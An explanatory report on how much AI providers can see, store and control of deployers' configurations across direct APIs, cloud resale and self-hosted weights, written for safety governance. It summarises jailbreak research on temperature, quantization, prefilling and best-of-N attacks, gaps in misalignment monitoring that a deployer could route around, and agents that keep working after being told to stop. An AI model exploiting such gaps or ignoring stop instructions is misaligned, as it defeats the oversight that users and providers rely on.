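# What AI providers can see of how their models are deployed: direct APIs, cloud resale and self-hosted weights

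## Deployment configuration and the three ways a model reaches its users

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to continue a piece of text. How the model behaves in a product also depends on settings its deployer chooses: the instructions it receives before a conversation, how randomly it picks words, which other programs it may use, and whether anything checks its answers. The company that trained the model often relies on those settings when it argues that the model is safe. But a different company frequently chooses them, and sometimes runs the model on machines the first company cannot access.

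The **provider** is the organisation that developed the model and is responsible for its safety. The **deployer** is the organisation that uses the model, either by building on the provider's service or by running the weights itself. If an airline builds a booking assistant on Claude, Anthropic is the provider, the airline is the deployer and the passengers are the users. EU documents call many companies like the airline "downstream providers". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, separates these roles because each can cause problems. For example, a user may try to trick the model, and a deployer may lie about which model it is running.

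### What a deployment configuration contains

The **deployment configuration** is everything set at deployment that shapes the model's behaviour. Its main fields are these:

| Field | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained snapshot produces the answers | `claude-fable-5-2` instead of `claude-fable-5-1` |
| Numerical precision | How many bits store each weight | 8 bits, where the provider tested with 16 |
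| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's words | "Answer only questions about bookings" |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the choice of each word | A temperature of 0.7 |
| Tools | Other programs the model may call | A web search |
| Filters | Separate programs that check what goes in or comes out | A classifier that blocks instructions for making nerve agents |

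Newer models add new fields. Claude Fable 5.2 has an "effort" setting with five levels, which controls how deeply the model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the default is high, whereas the default on the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 is medium. A deployer that switches between the two models without specifying effort therefore changes the effort level too, and gets no error message about it.

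### Requests, system prompts and temperature

Most deployers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over a network. A request to Anthropic's API contains the conversation so far, a limit on the length of the answer, and a separate field for the system prompt. The service is stateless, meaning it does not carry a conversation over between requests, so the deployer's software resends the earlier turns and the system prompt each time. Whoever processes the request therefore receives the full system prompt, and the deployer can change it between conversations.

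A system prompt is ordinary text that might give the model a role, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. Providers train their models to give these instructions weight, but the instructions only influence the answer. A filter, by contrast, is a separate program that can block an answer whatever the model wrote.

Sampling takes a little more explaining. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score *z* for every token it knows, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. **Temperature**, written *T*, divides the scores before that conversion:

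*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.7 they are about 77%, 18% and 4%, so the least likely token comes up half as often. Close to zero, the model picks the top token nearly every time. A provider might want to cap the temperature because a higher setting makes unlikely outputs more common, and its tests may not have covered those outputs well.

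Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the third token in the example is excluded because the first two already add up to 91%. An older version of Anthropic's API reference gives temperature a range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1, and says that results are not fully deterministic even at 0, so the same request can produce different answers without anything being wrong.

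Some providers have been removing deployers' control over these settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic allowed a request to set temperature or top-p but not both. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values now produce an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, states that it ignores all three for Claude Opus 4.7. A deployer could set a temperature of 0.2 through OpenRouter without realizing that it has no effect. A ceiling on temperature therefore matters for models that still accept the setting, and for weights that a deployer runs itself, where the deployer's own software samples the output.

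### The three routes

On the first route, the **direct API**, the provider runs the machines and the deployer's request goes straight to them.

The second is **cloud resale**, in which a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to the model alongside its other services. In provider-operated resale, the provider still runs the model and processes the requests, while the cloud company sends the bill. In cloud-operated resale, the cloud company runs the model and processes the requests inside its own boundary. The two can look alike to a customer, though Anthropic lists "Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed)" and "Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)" as separate products. Requests can also resemble those sent through the direct API. For example, AWS's *Request and Response* page for Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service includes temperature as an optional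 field.

Under **self-hosting**, the deployer runs the weights on machines it controls, whether it downloaded the weights freely or holds them under a licence. Requests go from the deployer's software to those machines, so the provider receives none of them and, where the weights are public, may not know the deployment exists.

### Safety cases and what they assume

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method came to AI from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) places its formal introduction in the United Kingdom and mentions cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among its later uses. The definition quoted there requires a case that the system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The operating environment matters because tests of a model behind a filter provide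 much weaker evidence about the same model without one.

A **deployment assumption** is a statement about the configuration that such an argument relies on. Take a provider whose safety case assumes that a certain customer:

1. uses model snapshot M, the exact version the provider tested;
2. uses the system prompt the provider approved;
3. sets the temperature to 0.7 or lower;
4. keeps an output filter switched on, which checks each answer before the user sees it.

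Any of the four can lapse without anyone intending harm. An engineer might switch to a compressed copy of the model to save money, or add a line to the prompt after a complaint. Someone might raise the temperature because the answers are dull. A manager might have the filter turned off for the afternoon because it blocked a few legitimate questions.

Companies' actual safety arguments depend on the same kinds of settings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' published safety policies, quotes three safeguards from the framework of xAI, the developer of Grok: safety training, system prompts that enforce a basic refusal policy, and filters for queries about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Only the training is in the weights, so the prompts and filters have to be present in each deployment. The assessment gave xAI's deployment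 measures a score of 19% and criticized the company for, among other things, not tying its prompts and filters to any particular level of danger, which makes it unclear how much of the safety argument still holds if one of them is missing.

The settings also need to be considered together. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a systems engineering method that looks for hazards in how parts interact. Input filters, output monitoring and identity checks may each work in isolation and still combine badly. For example, a new system prompt that tells the model to answer in Welsh could defeat an output filter trained on English. Clause 4 of the example would still be technically true, but the filter would no longer do what the safety case requires.

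### What the EU's Code of Practice asks of providers

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed public statement of what a provider should learn about its models in use. Independent experts drafted the code, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission was still working from the July 2025 measures in October 2026, when it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret one of the commitments.

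The European Commission's text requires signatories to write a report on each model justifying why its risks are acceptable. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and the provider's assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into their systems. The provider must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, the model gains new tools, or its use changes materially.

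The provider must also monitor the model after release, including inside any of its own products that use the model. For other companies' products, the code lets the provider choose from several methods, including user feedback, bug bounties, watching public forums, collecting reports of broken usage rules, and "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" of inputs and outputs.

These duties extend roughly as far as the provider's knowledge. A signatory must be able to describe in detail how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The time limit for updating a report runs from when the provider becomes aware of the reason for an update. No measure requires a provider to verify a customer's prompt, temperature or filter. A provider could honestly record all four clauses of the example as assumptions, hear nothing to the contrary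 for a year, and comply on this point even if the filter was off the whole time.

Enforcement alone does not close that gap, because a request for documents can obtain only what the provider knows. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

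### Seeing, storing, controlling and proving

When people say that a provider "has visibility" into a deployment, they can mean at least four different things.

A provider *sees* a setting if it passes in readable form through a machine the provider runs, and *stores* it if the provider keeps a record afterwards. Under **zero data retention**, the company that processes a request keeps neither the prompt nor the answer once it has finished, so a provider can see a setting without storing it. It could compare each system prompt with the approved one as it arrived, but would be unable to say a month later what a particular prompt had contained. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and rules out its older zero-retention arrangements for that model unless it expressly agrees to one.

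*Controlling* a setting means being able to limit it. An API that rejects any request with a temperature above 0.7 controls the setting in the third clause of the example, and nobody needs to read logs to check that customers comply. A provider can also control a setting without seeing it. For example, it could ship self-hosted weights with software that caps the temperature, and never receive any requests. The cap would last only until the deployer replaced the software.

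*Proving* a setting means having evidence that does not depend on trusting the party it concerns. A customer can send the provider a screenshot of its configuration file. If genuine, the screenshot shows what the file contained at that moment, but not whether the running system used it. The provider's logs have a similar weakness, because a regulator has to trust the provider not to have altered them.

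Ansari makes nearly the same distinctions, calling them monitoring, enforcement and verification, and counts keeping logs as part of monitoring. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in that survey already rest on technology in commercial use. These ratings are largely one person's judgement (a second rater checked seven and agreed on five). More important here than the count is that the mechanisms are ready only if the deployer cooperates. What a provider can see and store depends on where the requests go. It needs proof when they go elsewhere and it has no independent reason to believe what it is told about them.

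Two technologies are directly relevant to proof. A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. **Confidential computing** is the practice of running workloads inside TEEs so that data stays protected while in use.

**Remote attestation** is a protocol in which hardware signs a statement of what software it loaded, so that a distant party can check the software. A provider might use it to check a machine it has never had access to, instead of relying on the deployer's assurance.

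The European Commission's code already mentions attested trusted execution environments, but for a different purpose, which is to protect a provider's unreleased weights from theft while the model is running.

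## Which settings change how safely a model behaves

Providers need to know which settings affect safety enough to be worth checking, because checking a setting across thousands of deployments takes work. Researchers can test the effects of temperature and numerical precision most directly, because anyone can change both on a model with public weights and measure how its answers differ. Most experiments count either refusals of harmful requests or successful **jailbreaks** (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

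### Sampling settings

In 2023 Huang and colleagues showed that changing only the decoding settings, such as temperature, could get harmful answers from open models. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), a study of how random changes to prompts affect refusals, also found that a higher temperature made harmful requests succeed more often. But it ranked sampling last among four influences on safety, behind extra safety training, model size and numerical precision.

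Later results are mixed. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested jailbreaks at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. In most models, more jailbreaks succeeded at the higher settings, though some models hardly changed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Llama-based models always gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7 than at 0, but temperature had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. The increase can be large for a particular attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one jailbreak method succeeded 2% of the time at 0 and 20% at 1.

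Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B responded inconsistently to 5.1% of the prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1, for example refusing on one run and partly answering on another. Yet the four models' overall rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), possibly because some of the answers were too incoherent to count as help.

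This inconsistency matters because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 64% for 20 attempts when *p* is 5%. At temperatures close to 0, repeated attempts mostly return the same answer, so asking again helps much less.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger experiment, with about 322,000 responses from nine models. Raising the temperature changed the average success rate of attacks only modestly, but it made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable. The study's measure of instability reached 53% at a temperature of 1.

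The 2023 finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Higher temperatures make refusals less reliable, and in some models they also raise the average rate of harmful answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run matched the verdict from repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. A provider that tests each prompt once at temperature 0 may therefore miss failures that users will see at temperature 1. Published results are also hard to compare because most jailbreak papers neither fix nor report the temperature, according to *The Great Pretender* (2026).

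### Removing the setting instead of watching it

A provider that runs its own API can avoid much of this problem by not letting deployers change the setting. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support custom values for temperature or top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, unlike GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they appear to accept custom sampling when reasoning is off.

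The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default value of 1.

Anthropic's similar restriction on Claude Fable 5.2 also covers the earlier Claude Fable 5.1. Any non-default temperature or top-p returns an error on Fable 5.1, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many providers' models.

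Fixing the value also changes what the safety case should contain. If the provider sets the temperature at 1 for everyone, the example's assumption of 0.7 or lower is false for every request, so the provider would have to drop the clause and test the model at 1.

OpenAI's changelog gives no reason for the restriction, so the restriction is weak evidence that the company considers high temperatures dangerous. The safety case for restricting **prefilling** is clearer. Some APIs let a developer prefill an answer by writing its opening words, which the model then continues. Refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, and Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites experiments in which a compliant opening bypassed refusal in open models. Anthropic's API returns an error for any prefilled request to Claude Fable 5.2.

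### Numerical precision

**Quantization** stores a model's weights with fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file is about a quarter of the original size. Deployers like these copies because they are cheaper to run and nearly as capable, and people usually check only their capability.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quality checks are a reliable guide to safety, using 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score went up. Seven of the nine came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. A company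 that screened for quality alone would probably have approved all nine.

Prasad and Pal's results were more reassuring. Quantizing models to 4 bits, also with AWQ, left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Quantization and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

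The two studies used different models and different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. Kaya offers another explanation, based on experiments with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B showed the opposite effect when Kaya prefilled a compliant opening. Its rate of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% as judged by another model, and Kaya's own labels showed a larger increase. The third model showed no significant change.

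To find out why, Kaya treated the quantized model as the original weights *W* plus a rounding error *E*, and built a series of models of the form

*W* + *aE*

with *a* set to −1, ½, 1 and 2. At *a* = 1 the model reproduces the real 4-bit copy. If any disturbance of that size weakened or strengthened refusals, the pattern of the error would not matter. But six random errors of the same size changed Llama's compliance by only about one point on average, whereas the real error changed it by roughly seven points for each unit of *a*. Reversing the error moved the estimate in the opposite direction, although that result was not statistically significant by itself. At half the real error, compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points, while a standard check of how well the model predicts text barely registered a difference.

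Two 4-bit copies of one model can differ in safety because quantization methods round the weights differently. The example's first clause, that the customer uses snapshot M, therefore needs to identify the exact build, not just the model name and bit count. On this evidence, an 8-bit copy is a safer choice, since none of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a shift that remained significant after statistical correction.

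A deployer may run an unaltered copy of the provider's weights and still have a less safe system. While a model writes, the serving software keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a key–value cache, and it can quantize those results too. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its text prediction worsened by only about 3%, and no single bit width was safe for every model. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* similarly found that seven techniques for speeding up a model's internal calculations degraded safety across ten models. Precision therefore depends on the serving software as well as the model file, and a provider without access to either would have to infer the change from the outputs.

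### System prompts

Changes to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok have twice altered its public behaviour, and the company said it had authorised neither change. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, xAI's founder. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, said an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. According to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, the company reversed the change once users began pointing it out.

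The second incident came on 14 May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

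These incidents show that a few lines of text can change a widely used product without retraining, but they were not controlled experiments and provide no refusal rate to compare with the quantization figures. xAI was both provider and deployer, so it could have read the running prompt at any time, yet in February it acted only after users complained. Seeing a prompt helps if someone, or some program, compares it with the approved version. Publishing the approved prompt lets outsiders examine it but does not prove that the live system uses it.

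The approved prompt may also be only part of the instructions a model receives. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it reads, and recommends auditing those files. OpenAI's guide also suggests wording that makes the model ask for permission less often, including a line saying that reversible tasks need no approval. The guide does not measure how much such wording changes the model's behaviour. A deployer could leave the approved system prompt unchanged and put the same line in a project file. The second clause of the example would then still be true, even though the model acted with less supervision.

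### Tools and filters

Tools affect the consequences of a mistake as well as its likelihood. A model that can only write text might suggest deleting the wrong file, whereas one with a file-deletion tool can delete it. OpenAI's older advice for GPT-5, in the same guide, is that a model should be much quicker to ask the user before deleting a file or making a payment than before searching for a file or looking up a product. The advice is sensible, but it includes no measured error rate for either kind of tool. It also implies that a list of tools is an incomplete record, since the rules for using them matter too.

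Filters have at least been tested. *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization* placed a jailbreak detector in front of several models and found that it considerably reduced successful attacks. The researchers tested their own proprietary detector, so an independent trial would be more convincing. Their detector also screened prompts, whereas the filter in the example screens answers, so the result is weak evidence of how much protection is lost when a manager turns that filter off.

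Filters can also change which model answers a request. Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers that cover more categories than those on Claude Opus 5, including one for biology. When a classifier declines a request, a deployer can have the API automatically retry it on another model, which for Fable 5.2 is Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic. A safety case for a deployment that uses these retries has to cover both models and both sets of filters.

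### Ranking the fields

By strength of evidence, the five fields rank as follows:

1. **Numerical precision.** Controlled comparisons show large changes in refusals, and Kaya's experiments trace some of them to the rounding itself. The direction is hard to predict, and most of the tested models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.
2. **Sampling settings.** Several studies agree that higher temperatures make refusals less consistent. They disagree on average harm, and their results on small open models may not carry over to flagship models.
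3. **System prompts.** The Grok incidents are real and public, but a provider would also want to know how much a small, ordinary edit changes the refusal rate.
4. **Filters.** The detector's developers ran the test themselves. A more useful experiment would compare one deployment with its output filter on and off.
5. **Tools.** OpenAI's advice identifies plausible risks without measuring them. Useful data would show how often the same model causes harm with different tools and permissions.

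For a deployment that handles dangerous subjects or takes actions on its own, a provider should check the filter and the tool permissions before the temperature. A missing filter removes an entire safeguard, and a new payment tool can turn a bad answer into a financial loss, whereas an 8-bit copy of a model may behave almost exactly like the original.

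## Direct APIs: what the provider sees and where its view stops

On a direct API, every request passes through the provider's machines in readable form, so the provider sees more of the configuration than on any other route, though still not everything. Suppose an airline's booking assistant runs on OpenAI's API, and a passenger asks it to move a flight to Thursday.

### What arrives with a request

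The airline's software adds its own settings to the passenger's message and sends both to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the company's Responses API, lists more than two dozen fields. The most relevant ones are:

- `model`, the name of the model that should answer;
- `instructions`, the system prompt;
- `input`, the passenger's message and any earlier turns the airline resends;
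- `temperature`, from 0 to 2 on models that accept it;
- `tools`, the programs the model may call, with a description of each;
- `moderation`, which runs OpenAI's own filter on the input, the output or both;
- `safety_identifier`, a code that stands for the passenger.

A provider that wants to check these fields has to read them on every request, because they can change between turns. For example, when a request continues from an earlier response, the earlier instructions do not carry over, and the airline can supply different ones.

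Earlier turns are harder to trust. OpenAI presumes that messages labelled as the assistant's came from the model, but the airline's software could have written them. If the software fabricated a turn in which the assistant agreed to skip an identity check, the model might then skip it.

Claude Fable 5.2 has a partial safeguard against this. Its answers include blocks of reasoning, which the deployer normally sends back with the next request, and Anthropic ties each block to the conversation that produced it. According to Anthropic, the API by default rejects a request that returns these blocks after the deployer has changed the system prompt, the tool list or an earlier message. But this only checks that a conversation is consistent with its earlier turns. A deployer can leave the blocks out, or start a new conversation with a different prompt, and get no error.

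### What the provider checks in real time

With GPT-5, OpenAI added classifiers that sort requests by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs more checks. It may restrict or block an individual user's identifier, currently over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. These classifiers look for dangerous content, so the airline switching off one of its own filters should not trigger them.

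GPT-6 Astra has a second system, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions, for instance before it deletes data or transfers something sensitive. The system runs asynchronously, without holding up the agent, so a deletion may be complete before it raises an alert. An alert that OpenAI has paused a request shows only that the company registered a block, not that the agent stopped.

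Coverage also depends on how the deployer connects. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system monitors requests to the Responses API but can stop a conversation automatically only if the deployer uses one of three methods of preserving context. It does not cover the older Chat Completions API. That gap is limited because OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra call tools only through the Responses API, but a deployer could still use Chat Completions to have the model write commands as ordinary text, then run them with its own code.

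### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' results. Customers can apply for less retention, and OpenAI can insist on more:

| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI keeps them in its abuse logs for up to 30 days |
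| Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI leaves them out of the abuse logs, but product features can still store them |
| Zero Data Retention | OpenAI leaves them out of the abuse logs, and its main text endpoints ignore any instruction to store a response |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it |
| Private Retention | OpenAI keeps them in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires it |

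Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some features store data regardless of the agreement. Its Conversations endpoint, for example, keeps content until the customer deletes it. Anthropic also still keeps files that customers upload through its Files API.

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a customer with a zero-retention agreement if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a dishonest customer time to change its behaviour. The new records begin only once Safety Retention is in place, so OpenAI cannot go back and read earlier prompts.

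Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. If its classifiers flag a conversation as breaking the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

Anthropic's strongest models have stricter rules. Its *Covered Models* lists six that need extra safeguards, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 to their 5.2 versions in November. The 30-day minimum retention for Claude Fable 5.2 applies to all six. The API rejects requests to the 5.2 models from an organisation or workspace that has not turned retention on. Some eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for internal business applications, but the real-time classifiers still check all their traffic.

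According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read the text stored for customers that previously had zero retention. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether their most advanced models need this kind of retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI expected to offer those models to businesses without keeping customers' data. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are both designed to preserve automated monitoring while the customer controls the stored records.

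### What only stored records reveal

A classifier that reads one request at a time can miss an attack spread across many ordinary-looking requests. Anthropic's main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, each with a small chance of working, in the hope that one will. A program that compares the requests can easily detect that they are nearly identical.

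Cyberattacks can have the same structure. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes a description of requests that each look like normal research but together suggest an attempted attack. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who coordinate across several accounts and agents that keep working after a user tells them to stop.

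The argument is convincing in principle, but Anthropic's explanation of the policy does not include the number of attacks the stored data has exposed. Storage also helps only with traffic the provider receives. An attacker who sends half of their requests to OpenAI and half to Anthropic leaves each company with an incomplete record.

Stored requests also help the provider check a deployment's configuration. Suppose the airline changed its system prompt on the 3rd of the month and a passenger complained on the 20th. With 30 days of records, the provider could find the first request that used the new prompt and count how many followed. It would have had to catch the change as it happened if the airline had zero retention. If the complaint came two months later, the standard logs would be gone. Any flagged conversations that survived would be a poor substitute, because they are unusual and may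 not show how the assistant was normally set up.

### What stays on the deployer's side

The model in the example cannot change a booking itself, so it writes a call to a function, perhaps named `change_booking`, with the new date. The airline's software runs the function and sends the result back. OpenAI receives the function's name and description, the call and the result, but not the function's code. If the function also charged the passenger's card, OpenAI would not see the charge unless the description, call or result included it.

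How much OpenAI can see of a tool's work depends on where the tool runs. OpenAI operates its built-in web search and can run code for the model on its own machines. Other tools connect through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for linking models to outside services. OpenAI sees the request to such a service and the reply, but the service's owner decides how to handle the request and how long to keep the data.

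A deployer can require approval before the model uses an MCP tool. The API then waits for a message whose `approve` field is true or false. The provider cannot tell whether a person read the request and decided or the deployer's code approves everything automatically. A safety case that assumes that a person approves payments would therefore have to rely on the deployer's word, even though the provider has a complete record of the approvals.

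The provider knows little about the end user, either. OpenAI recommends that deployers send a safety identifier but does not require one, and it advises them to hash the user's email address or account name into a code that does not identify the person. The identifier lets OpenAI link one passenger's requests and block that passenger without blocking the airline. But the airline chooses the code, so it could send the same one for every passenger or a new one for each conversation. OpenAI also depends on the airline to stop a blocked passenger from opening another account.

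### When a router handles the request first

Many deployers send requests through a router, or gateway, that connects to several providers. The provider then receives the router's version of the request. Routers can ignore some settings, as OpenRouter does for Claude Opus 4.7, or alter them. LiteLLM warned that its older versions did not recognise GPT-6 Astra's name, so they passed on the temperature and output limit unchanged, and OpenAI rejected the requests. The planned fix was to extend LiteLLM's existing handling of GPT-5 models, which implies that LiteLLM normally adjusts these settings before they reach OpenAI.

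Routers can also affect what the provider knows about users. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how deployers can send per-user codes through Vercel's gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Without such codes, a provider may struggle to distinguish one abusive user from others on the same account.

The provider's record is still the best evidence of what the model processed, because it shows the request after any changes. It is weak evidence of what the deployer asked for. It also does not show what the user read, since a router or the deployer's software can rewrite the answer on its way back. Protecting requests from such changes requires security measures at the router.

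### The four clauses on a direct API

If the safety case in the running example covered the airline, OpenAI could check its four clauses to different degrees:

1. **Snapshot M.** OpenAI runs the model, so it knows which build answered and at what numerical precision. The name in the request may not be enough to establish this later. Some names include a date, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated `gpt-6-astra`. To show which build was running on a particular day, OpenAI would need its internal records.
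2. **The approved system prompt.** OpenAI can compare the instructions in every request with the approved text, allowing for parts that change, such as the date. It cannot confirm that the prompt is true. A prompt might describe the users as licensed pharmacists, and OpenAI could read that description without knowing who was typing. Nor does an approved prompt prove that the airline is using the model for the approved purpose.
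3. **A temperature of 0.7 or lower.** On models that accept the setting, OpenAI can read it and reject anything higher. It must also deal with requests that leave the field out, because the model then uses a default value, which may be above the limit. On the older version of Anthropic's API described earlier, that default was 1.
4. **An output filter that is switched on.** If the airline uses OpenAI's `moderation` field, OpenAI can see whether the output setting is "block" or merely "score". If the airline runs its own filter after the answer arrives, OpenAI sees nothing. The airline could also send each answer to OpenAI's separate moderation service, but OpenAI would not know whether the airline acted on the result, and it keeps no abuse logs for that service.

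The fourth clause is the weakest. A provider could solve much of the problem, and control the safeguard itself, by rewriting the clause to require the provider's own filter in blocking mode and rejecting any request that doesn't use it. OpenAI currently leaves the request field for the filter optional.

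## Models resold through clouds

A company that buys Claude from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can choose a service run by Anthropic or one run by AWS. Other clouds also sell models in both ways, so a provider needs to know which service a customer bought as well as which cloud it uses.

### Two ways to buy Claude from AWS

AWS resells Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic operates it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS checks who the customer is, controls access and collects payment, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts and answers. The data retention rules are the same as on the direct API. At sign-up, the customer has to create an Anthropic organisation, tell Anthropic its country and intended use, and accept Anthropic's usage policy.

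Claude on Amazon Bedrock is cloud-operated resale. AWS runs the machines, processes the requests, sets the rate limits and sends the bill, and the customer needs no account with Anthropic. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS sets up a deployment account, a closed-off area of its cloud, for each model provider and runs that provider's models there. Requests stay on AWS's network, and the provider cannot access the account.

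If the airline's booking assistant ran on Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would receive a passenger's request to move a flight, along with the system prompt, tool list and sampling settings. On Bedrock, these would go only to AWS. The airline's programmers can tell which service they are using by the web address their software calls, which contains `aws-external-anthropic` for Claude Platform on AWS and `bedrock` for Bedrock.

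The location of the machines is a less reliable guide. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS using AWS's infrastructure, but for older workspaces it may process requests elsewhere. Prompts to both services can therefore be on Amazon's machines, although Anthropic processes them for only one of the services. AWS still describes Claude Platform on its product page as handling data outside AWS, which appears out of date for new workspaces.

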